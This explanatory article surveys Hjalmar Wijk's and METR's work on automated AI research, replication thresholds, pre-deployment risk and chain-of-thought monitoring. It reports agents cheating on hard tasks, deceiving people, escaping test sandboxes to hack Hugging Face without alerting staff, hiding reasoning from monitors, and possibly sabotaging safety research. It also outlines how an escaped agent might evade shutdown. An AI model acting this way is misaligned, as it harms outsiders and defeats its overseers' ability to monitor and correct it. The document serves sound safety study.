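# Hjalmar Wijk on the Risks of Automating AI Research and Development

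## Who is Hjalmar Wijk, and what has Wijk said about automating AI research?

Hjalmar Wijk is an AI safety researcher and the chief scientist of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. He works on threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm and which capabilities it would need. One threat model METR studies involves the automation of AI research and development (R&D). AI companies' systems already help with code and experiments, and could in time do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, with little or no human labour. People who worry about this fear an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and capabilities rise far faster than they would under human research.

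### Career and role

Before joining METR, Wijk studied AI risk and strategy at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and at the Centre on Long-Term Risk, according to METR's staff page *Hjalmar Wijk*. He has a master's degree from Oxford and left a doctorate in computer science there for his current work. His earlier writing was more theoretical. On the discussion forum LessWrong, for example, he tried to describe the problem of aligning AI with human intentions without relying on words such as "agency" or "goals".

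METR began in the autumn of 2022 as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit under its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Wijk was there early. In a 2023 answer collected in LessWrong's *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, he called ARC Evals' tests of a new OpenAI model "sort of a trial run". He concluded that somebody urgently needed to work out how to test models for dangerous capabilities.

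His role has since widened. He is the lead author of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, and according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he and Ajeya Cotra led the research behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that pilot study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored those models. The study covered internal deployment, which is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too.

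### What automating AI research would mean

AI research involves several kinds of work. Researchers come up with ideas, such as a change in how a model learns from its data. They write the code and run experiments, usually on models much smaller than the one the company finally wants, then read the results and decide whether to keep, change or drop each idea. The ideas they keep go into a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. When these ideas let the same amount of computing power achieve more, that is called algorithmic progress.

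METR says the abilities it measures range "from suggesting small code edits to fully autonomous AI research". A system at the low end saves a researcher some typing or an afternoon of debugging, but the researcher still chooses the problem and notices when a result looks wrong, so human hours continue to limit the pace. If the system can replace the researcher, the pace is limited instead by how many copies the company can run and how much computing power it can give them for experiments.

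Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, based its risk report of February 2026 on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was not near the far end of that range, where research is fully automated. To check, the company asked 16 of its staff, among other things, whether the model could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected to the inference that risk is low if research is not fully automated. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people kept charge of the overall direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress might still speed up enormously and increase the risks that Anthropic was considering.

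The objection is an argument about what could happen; METR did not measure such a speed-up. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk from this particular model was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model substantially automating a risky field of science. But the objection matters for what the term means. If the large effects can arrive while people still hold the top jobs, it is too late to start worrying when AI replaces the last researcher. How large those effects might be depends on whether labour or computing power limits research.

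### The replication threshold of 2023

In August 2023, Wijk published *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, his most substantial signed text on danger thresholds, though it is not about automating AI research. The post tried to define when an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions on a computer in pursuit of a goal, becomes a serious concern. His colleagues had already tested some agents and judged the risk from them low because the agents failed at a variety of simple tasks. Those results placed the agents below the danger threshold but didn't show where the threshold was, so Wijk wanted to sketch it.

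An agent in a data centre that nobody monitors might have internet access, some money and a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To meet the threshold, it must, without human help, earn more than its running costs, buy computing power with the surplus and install working copies of itself on it, coping with whatever goes wrong. It must also have a plausible chance of surviving attempts to shut it down, either by hiding well or by drawing computing power from many sources.

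Nobody can test in a laboratory whether an agent would really escape the police or amass billions of dollars. So Wijk made four simplifying assumptions:

- An agent that can go from one copy to a few can go on to many.
- Resilience against opposition need only be plausible.
- The world changes no more than one might expect over about a year. A website closes, say, or a bank tightens its checks a little.
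- Where a real trial would be unsafe or impractical, testers assume circumstances that favour the agent.

All four make the threshold easier to reach than real-world success. Wijk did this deliberately, because he wanted a worrying result to prompt a deeper study that could confirm or dispel the worry. An agent that reached the threshold might therefore still fail badly outside the laboratory, as Wijk acknowledged. He called his case for thinking such an agent could evade shutdown "very shallow", and wrote that he knew little about the matter.

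Even the simplified assessment would be expensive and full of judgement calls, so he proposed using sets of bounded tasks instead. Almost any agent past the threshold could do the tasks in one set. Others were harder, borderline tasks, and success at even a few of them would justify a thorough investigation. A developer could then commit to never training a model that would let an agent pass some fraction of the borderline tasks, for example half. The proposal resembles what companies now call a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt under a company's published safety rules.

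AI research plays a modest part in the post. Wijk treated research and self-improvement, like earning money and staying hidden, as ways for an agent to get past obstacles. Many of the proposed tasks involve machine learning, but he explained that he chose them partly because such systems would probably be relatively strong at coding. The post does raise a concern that METR later made central. Wijk thought it very hard to bound the risk from a system that acts beyond human control and also improves itself, because it might become more capable in the fields where it could do most harm, such as the design of biological weapons. He judged that an agent would be past the threshold if it could gather its own data and retrain a model to perform better, since it could plausibly fix its remaining weaknesses.

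### From replication to research

By 2024 METR regarded the replication work as a success. In a job advertisement, METR claimed credit for making it normal to test for replication, and cited AI companies' pledges to the White House to run such tests.

One critic of the idea, replying to a 2024 post called *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, argued that people had confused a benchmark with a threat model. The critic said researchers first studied replication because it was concrete, easy to measure, and roughly correlated with other dangers, but later readers came to treat it as the danger itself. Wijk's post gives some support to each side. Its task lists are clearly stand-ins for something harder to measure, but it opens with a threat model in the ordinary sense, a description of what a replicating system might do to the world.

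Wijk was more guarded about rogue agents in later comments than in the post. He thought shutting all of them down might be quite tough, but that people could certainly limit their scale. He also accepted that in ordinary circumstances it would be surprising if such agents could compete with legitimate actors who own far more GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Another commenter pointed out that an AI system need not escape to do damage, since its developer might give it wide powers inside the company with few controls. Wijk agreed that he had stated his claim too broadly, because his argument covered only agents that operate independently, outside the laboratory.

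Those two concessions shift attention towards the companies. An escaped agent would be short of chips, while a system working inside a leading AI company has plenty of them, along with the code and the data, and the company wants it to do research. Replication requires an agent to break away from human control, which most people would try to stop. AI R&D automation can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and companies have commercial reasons to pursue it.

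METR announced its own shift toward testing AI R&D capabilities in May 2024, when it advertised for engineers to build the tests. It explained that the risk from systems able to improve themselves substantially is hard to bound. AI that automated AI research might set off a "capabilities explosion", with new dangerous abilities appearing faster than society could protect itself against them. METR had started on tests to determine when a model's research skills call for stronger protection, such as security that could withstand attack by a state. It also hoped to build tests that track progress smoothly, so that nobody would be taken by surprise. These are early-warning evaluations, meant to show that a dangerous capability is approaching.

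The advertisement and Wijk's post from nine months earlier share the premise, in almost the same words, that the risk from self-improvement is difficult to bound. There was also an organisational link, since METR wanted its new recruits to work with the threat modelling team on evaluating research skills. But the argument may not have originated with Wijk. His post credits colleagues with many of its ideas, so the premise may have been common at METR before either text appeared. METR has remained interested in the subject. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, partly to track recursive self-improvement, and in November it published a second review of Anthropic's account of automated research.

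### The comments on agency, March 2024

Wijk's most direct signed remark on AI improving AI came in a dispute over the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). A LessWrong author had argued that existing models already qualified as AGI because they fell within the human range on enough abilities. Wijk disagreed quite strongly. He pointed out that most people can make a living without supervision by finding and doing work that others will pay for, often entirely on a computer, and that the models of the time could not. The author conceded that this was the more telling kind of objection.

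Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, then suggested that all of Wijk's examples reflected one weakness in the models, their poor agency skills. He expected that a group of models left alone for weeks, each with its own computer and internet access, would produce something entertaining but useless, whereas randomly chosen people would find jobs and form societies. Wijk agreed that agency was an important part of the remaining gap. He added that the gap might not be too difficult to close, and that closing it could lead to "rapid further recursive improvements", in which each better system helps to build the next.

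That is one possibility that depends on another, and the main purpose of the reply was to insist that the gap existed. The term "agency skills" was Kokotajlo's. With no date or probability, the statement is weak evidence as a forecast. Its reasoning is more interesting, because it makes the step from useful assistant to self-improving system depend on the ability to work alone for long periods, a practical skill that companies were already trying to train.

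Much of the gap has since closed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that entered Anthropic's products, although the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR judged that in February and March 2026 agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves, but could not have made them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

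### Whose views are these?

Wijk has published little under his own name, while METR has published a great deal, so it would be easy to confuse his views with METR's. He has warned against this himself, writing that the 2023 post "speaks for me and not the organization as a whole" and comparing its standing to that of a talk at a lab meeting. In November 2025 he posted a thread on X with rough thoughts on the threat models he is most focused on. When he linked to it from LessWrong, he said he expected many of his colleagues to disagree with him.

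The signed posts and comments are evidence of what Wijk thought at the time, not of any official position. The comments deserve less weight because he wrote them quickly, in reply to particular people, and partly retracted at least one. Everyone who signs a paper is committed to its findings, but a paper with several authors does not show who contributed a given argument, even when Wijk is listed first. METR's reviews, advertisements and reports state METR's position, and this includes the *Frontier Risk Report*, although Wijk helped lead the work.

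METR's texts about companies also call for caution because METR depends on those companies for access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review of its risk report, though it asked for no redactions. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could not veto the public text, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think important to its main assessment. If that report doesn't criticize a company for something, that is therefore weak evidence that METR had no such criticism.

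## How much could automated research speed up AI progress?

The argument for a large speed-up has four steps. AI systems become good enough to do AI research. A company then runs many copies of them, adding far more research labour than it could hire. The extra labour speeds up algorithmic progress. Better algorithms produce better AI systems, which do the next round of research even faster. The computer scientist I. J. Good described the result in 1964 as an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

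In a 2024 recruitment post, METR expressed the fear that new dangers could outpace society's response. That fear would be justified even if AI progress didn't accelerate forever, as long as AI advanced faster than people could build defences.

### Can AI systems do the whole job?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on automating AI research for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports the results. It distinguishes research engineers, who write code, run experiments and fix bugs, from research scientists, who form hypotheses and decide which ideas should get computing power. At the time, AI helped most with engineering. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have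 taken him hours.

AI has since taken on more of the work. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI R&D work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the podcaster Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel expects AI to take on the rest, because he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which it can measure. A system that persistently tries ideas from neighbouring fields could therefore be very useful without proposing a deep theory.

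Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, objected that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure. Someone has to turn a vague goal such as "more intelligent" into a score that an AI system can't game, and this takes costly data and test environments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that some good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he had commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the gains than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field, so AI systems that replace them could presumably do it too.

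This answer is decent for the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, but weaker for work that nobody knows how to score, such as choosing a research direction that will produce results in two years.

If some of that work stays manual, it could limit the overall speedup. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes this limit. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time on tasks AI can't do. Even if AI did the rest instantly, research would go only five times faster, because that fifth would take as long as before. If the manual part were a tenth, the limit would be ten times. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of human contribution. Progress might then be very rapid, with people still central to it.

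People who expect an explosion reply that faster research would soon automate the remaining tasks too. That seems plausible if those tasks are just harder versions of what AI does now. It seems much less plausible if AI has been taking over the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, because rapid progress on those would only mean that research is limited sooner by the tasks that are hard to automate.

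### More researchers, same chips

A company can copy a trained model far more easily than it can recruit a scientist, but copying the model doesn't add the chips needed to test research ideas. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly guessed that OpenAI used about half of its computing power for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter for serving customers. He speculated that once AI did the research, a company might use a fifth of its computing power to run its AI workers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training. On those figures, experiments would get only 1.2 times as much computing power as before.

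Beyond a certain point, AI progress might not get any faster without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the usual total computing power but far fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to make far less algorithmic progress must think that labour matters a great deal, and should then expect a company with a huge number of automated researchers to make far more.

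The thought experiment is good evidence against the view that chips are all that matters, but adding researchers may not speed up progress as much as having too few slows it down. A company with too few researchers wastes chips on badly chosen experiments. Adding a vast number of them would let it choose experiments better, stop the bad ones early and learn more from each, but at some point there may be little waste left to remove.

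### One company's share of progress

Wijk raised a different limit in a March 2025 comment, which he called maybe a "distracting technicality". He was responding to an estimate in which automation multiplied progress by 15, which seemed to him to assume that automation would reach a large fraction of the computing power that had been driving algorithmic progress. He considered a company that owns only 10% of that computing power and produces only 30% of the algorithmic progress it benefits from, while the rest comes from other companies, universities and open-source projects. If only this company automates its research, the multiplier applies only to the 30%.

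A calculation can illustrate Wijk's point, though he did not work out a total himself. Set the company's old pace of progress at 1. Its own contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, while the outside contribution stays at 0.7, so the new pace is 5.2 times the old one. If the company produced 80% of the progress it benefits from, the new pace would be 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 = 12.2 times the old one. Both calculations assume that outsiders continue at their old pace and that the company can still learn from them.

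Relying on outsiders makes the gain smaller but, unlike Amdahl's law, sets no ceiling on it. If automation multiplied its own research by 150, the company with a 30% share would still progress about 46 times faster than before.

Wijk expected the reduction to be small. He guessed that the leading company either is so far ahead that it already produces most of its own progress, or has close rivals that will automate their research at around the same time. He could imagine the effect slowing the early impact of automation "a little bit". He thought it might matter much more for a laboratory behind the frontier that stole a leading company's model weights and tried to start its own loop of self-improvement. Such a laboratory may owe nearly all its progress to others. If it produced only 10% of its progress itself, the same calculation gives a pace of only 2.4 times the old one.

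The person who replied agreed that frontier companies produce most algorithmic progress, but was less sure the effect was minor. They found it unclear how much the leader gains from companies slightly behind it, and thought this could make progress substantially slower, though the leader might be able to acquire those companies' GPUs. Wijk's two alternatives also leave out the case where rivals are close enough behind to matter but still take some months to automate, which might be a long time in a fast feedback loop.

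### Do ideas run out faster than AI improves?

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Better AI supplies more research labour, and progress speeds up if that labour grows faster than the work each improvement requires, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of AI software lets a company run twice as much AI labour on the same chips, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes the second in 9 months, and the third takes less than 7. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. If the work required exactly doubles each time, the pace stays constant. A shortage of chips for experiments would make acceleration harder.

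Toner and colleagues call these two outcomes "explosion" and "fizzle". In the explosion, the productivity boost grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond, while human involvement in the research falls towards zero. In the fizzle, AI does more and more of the research, but its results are too small to compound, and capabilities level off fairly early.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But people still did most AI research in early 2025, so any such estimate depends on the pattern holding when AI does the work much faster.

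Automation could speed up AI progress even in a fizzle, where no intelligence explosion follows. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* covers this case, in which progress speeds up partly because the number and quality of researchers would grow faster than before. A few years of unusually fast progress could be enough to cause the problem METR described in 2024, even if the pace then fell back.

### The doubling at Anthropic

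Until recently, most of this was theory. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this increase, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

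Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to calculate how much extra research labour a doubling would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thanks Wijk for comments, which doesn't show that he agrees with her. Her calculation has three stages:

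- **From overall progress to better methods.** Capabilities grow because companies use more training compute and because they find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, two in all. To reach four units with compute still supplying one, methods must supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up itself is uncertain.
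- **From better methods to labour.** She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. With the same chips, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
- **Diminishing returns.** After several months of faster progress the easy ideas have gone, which pushes her estimate up to perhaps ten times.

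Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less than that, because people in large teams get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, which fits her result well. But Toner and colleagues point out that people sometimes misjudge their own productivity.

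The tenfold figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If overall progress is only 1.4 times faster, and compute and better methods again contribute equally, the same calculation gives a labour gain of about three times before any allowance for diminishing returns. The square-root rule also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, contrary to the objection about experiments. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain means that AI has taken over at least nine-tenths of what researchers used to spend their time on. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 26%, although Claude presumably also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead.

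The evidence for the doubling is stronger than the evidence for Cotra's explanation of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This mildly supports forecasts of an explosion, though such obstacles may exist and not have begun to matter yet.

### Why experts still disagree

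People at the CSET workshop broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that this possibility justified preparing now, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was. One group expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still behind people in some important areas.

Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the matter, because each group can explain away evidence against its view. For example, when models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could blame a lack of general intelligence, while others blamed clumsy software that someone would soon fix. An explosion may therefore be difficult to detect in advance or rule out. The acceleration could even happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were used outside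 it.

They also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies. METR's worry depends on AI that is good at AI research also becoming good at dangerous things. Some participants thought this was obvious. Others thought each new field would require costly data or slow trial and error in the physical world, giving governments some time to react.

Patel's forecast is among the faster ones. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He then expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His reasons are the doubling at Anthropic, how quickly AI advanced in mathematics, and his view that AI research is unusually easy to score.

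The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. The workshop's slower group offers reasons to expect a date that late: the tasks AI has mastered may be the easily specified ones, and each advance may expose another task that people still have to do. Patel (2026) hosted a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. The two agreed that the difference was not huge.

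## Why might oversight and security fall behind?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how fast automated research will go, but some of its risks depend less on speed than on who does the work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) drew this distinction after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. If AI agents do most of a company's research, people may lose track of how the company builds and tests its models, even if research goes no faster than before. If research also speeds up, safety teams and governments have less time to respond to each new danger.

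People could end up checking a shrinking share of the work, AI systems that help with safety research could undermine that research, and models could become worth stealing before companies can protect them well. Each problem can arise while a company is using a model internally, before the public has access to it.

### People check less of the work

A team that makes 100 changes to its code in a week may have time to read them all. If AI agents raise that to 1,000 and the team still has time for only 100, it reads a tenth of them. If it picks those at random and recognises every bad change it reads, it has a 10% chance of catching a single bad change and about a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten. Spot checks therefore detect recurring faults fairly well but will probably miss a rare, serious one. Real reviewers do worse, because they also miss faults in the code they read.

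Clymer and colleagues expect competition to push companies in this direction, since a company that insists on reading everything will fall behind one that doesn't. By their definition, agents "automate most internal research and engineering" when a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. A company can reach this threshold without dismissing anyone. They recommend that when it does, its staff should still understand in detail how it trains its models and establishes that they are safe, and should already have tools to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power for unauthorised work.

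Outsiders can't make up for the missing checks while only the developer uses the model, because they have no chance to find and report problems. METR was confident that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk partly because it had been in public use without alarming reports.

### AI systems work on their own safeguards

Companies hand some of their safety research to AI. Agents may write the data that teaches a new model how to behave, run the experiments that test whether it is dangerous, or judge its answers. Clymer and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could sabotage any of these tasks to hide its misalignment. Its successors might then inherit the problem, and the company would be relying on safety evidence produced by the misaligned system.

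There is little sign so far that models are inclined to do this. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Wiblin cites a programming task on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. He says companies report much lower rates because cheating becomes that common only on very difficult or impossible tasks.

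That is only partly reassuring, because safety research is often difficult and its results can be hard to check, so agents doing it may behave the same way. A false result in a safety experiment misleads the company whether the agent was seeking power or just trying to appear to have done the job.

### Models become worth stealing

A model that can do AI research would be more useful to a thief than an ordinary chatbot. As Clymer and colleagues point out, the thief could use it to build more powerful models without recruiting a large team of scientists. The thief would still need chips. And Wijk argued in 2025 that a laboratory behind the frontier may owe most of its progress to others, which would limit how much it gained from automating its own research.

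Clymer and colleagues judged in 2025 that defending AI software against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort and measures far beyond those leading companies were taking. If automated research produces large advances within months, a company may have a dangerous model well before it can secure it. Attackers can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist.

Even fairly basic protections varied between companies in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights as of May, and Google DeepMind planned to require approval from more than one person. Wiblin knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. This is one control among many, so it is weak evidence of which company is most secure overall.

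### Why testing before release comes too late

METR made the general argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published on 17 January 2025. The post names no individual author, so it is evidence of METR's position, not Wijk's own. At the time, many companies' frontier safety policies, and much of the testing by outside groups, including METR, focused on making sure a model was safe before its public release. METR compared this to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense when the main risk is to the customer. But a powerful AI system can endanger people who never use it.

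METR described three risks that arise before release:

- **Theft.** Someone steals the model weights, or the methods needed to build a similar model, and uses them to do harm.
- **Internal misuse.** Employees use the model for harmful ends of their own, perhaps in secret. This requires no fault in the AI at all.
- **Unintended goals.** An AI agent pursues goals that nobody gave it. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines or try to win over human supporters, possibly while the company is still training it.

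A test just before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late to stop misuse or sabotage that has already happened inside the company. METR therefore recommended that companies test earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what their next models will be able to do, and avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. It also recommended better monitoring inside the company, and strong security for existing model weights before the company develops anything more powerful. For transparency, it recommended that companies publish how they decide whether to build larger models, disclose dangerous capabilities even in unreleased ones, and protect whistleblowers much better.

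METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, which it considered probably necessary but not enough. It also acknowledged that the last two recommendations can conflict, because keeping a model secret gives it some protection from thieves. Outside testing also creates a security risk, since every tester with access to private information becomes another target. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

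By October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made much the same point. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warned that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for overseeing advanced systems, especially because risks now emerged during development.

### Wijk's exchange with Greenblatt

Wijk had encountered a version of this argument in June 2024, in the comments on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. Wijk was explaining why tests of an agent's skills could help show that it was safe. He argued that a rogue agent would need enough cybersecurity skill to avoid being shut down easily, so clearly lacking that skill was fairly strong evidence that an agent couldn't survive on its own and pose a threat.

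Ryan Greenblatt, a commenter, accepted this for an agent that had escaped, but not for one its developer was still using. He said the second kind might cause serious problems even if it was too weak at cybersecurity to survive outside, though he added that this did not seem "that bad of a risk". Wijk conceded, "I made too broad a claim", and amended his original comment to exclude sabotage from within a laboratory.

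Wijk did not say that such sabotage was likely, and neither man estimated its probability. But the concession limits what a poor test result can prove, because an agent whose employer has already given it access does not need to be good at breaking in. Judging the risk from such an agent requires facts about the company that no test of the model alone can supply, such as what its agents are allowed to do and who watches them.

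### Inside the companies in 2026

METR looked for those facts in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which Wijk helped lead. It examined the means, motive and opportunity of agents inside the four companies, and judged that they could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments. It also found that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

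According to a passage quoted in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the study considered only how close agents were to taking over directly and quickly, and left out "all forms of indirect undermining of human control". Slow damage to safety research would presumably count as indirect, so METR's relatively reassuring conclusion doesn't cover it.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from restricted test environments and hacked other companies' servers during internal tests of their hacking abilities, as Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated the OpenAI case, in which agents had coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

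None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI's staff, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). This happened in a test of hacking, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would do such things in ordinary research. But it shows that harm to outsiders can begin before release, and that a company can't count on its agents to report one another.

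### Monitoring is becoming harder

If people can't read all the work, a company can have AI systems read it. One model typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. The monitor is often the company's own model, so it may be checking copies of itself. The company can show the monitor invented examples of misconduct to test whether it flags them. Wiblin said in May 2026 that companies mostly did not yet see collusion between copies as a problem, and so were not running such tests at scale.

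Monitoring was one of the more encouraging parts of METR's findings in early 2026. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thought that monitoring them by reading this reasoning was likely to work. But in December, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its pre-release tests of models. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

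AISI tested how much models can do without visible reasoning by giving them mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considered monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

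In November, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, although it measured this only through imperfect proxies. The admission carries some weight because OpenAI relies on such monitoring to argue that its own systems are safe.

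### Can AI speed up safety research too?

Automation could also help oversight and security keep up. A company that can run thousands of AI researchers can assign some of them to work on monitoring, security and tests for hidden goals. Clymer and colleagues include AI assistance among the measures that could protect model weights. Security may benefit especially quickly, because people can often check whether a flaw is real and whether a repair works. METR found that agents were already strong at finding software vulnerabilities, though this skill also helps attackers.

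Other safety work depends a lot on whether people can tell good results from bad ones. METR found agents significantly weaker at tasks that call for strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an opponent thinks. For now, that makes them poor at both carrying out sabotage and anticipating it. If AI gets better at capabilities research sooner than at safety research, because capabilities research is easier to score, automation could widen the gap between the two when it was supposed to close it.

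The company also needs a reason to trust the AI that does the work. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling justification for trusting them. That justification can't come only from the system itself. A company might use a model that people have checked thoroughly to help examine its stronger successor, then use that successor to help examine the next. This seems more promising if each model is only a little better than the last, but a fast feedback loop would make the steps between models larger or leave less time to check each one.

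Even a perfectly trustworthy automated AI researcher can't speed up everything. A government still needs time to pass a law, and a company needs time to build a secure data centre and train its staff. The company must also decide to use scarce chips for safety experiments when a rival may be using its own to build a better product.

The best time to make that choice may be while AI is already useful for safety research but not yet very dangerous. In its second *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

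## What can early-warning tests show, and how do company policies use them?

Companies set an early-warning threshold below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, so that they have time to act. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, but this would not show that they could automate research. Staying well below such a threshold is firmer evidence that a model cannot automate research.

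### Why a low score tells more than a high one

If a model fails at tasks that almost any automated researcher could do, such as repairing a broken training script, the company has good reason to think it can't run a research programme. But a model that does those tasks well may still be unable to do the rest of a researcher's job.

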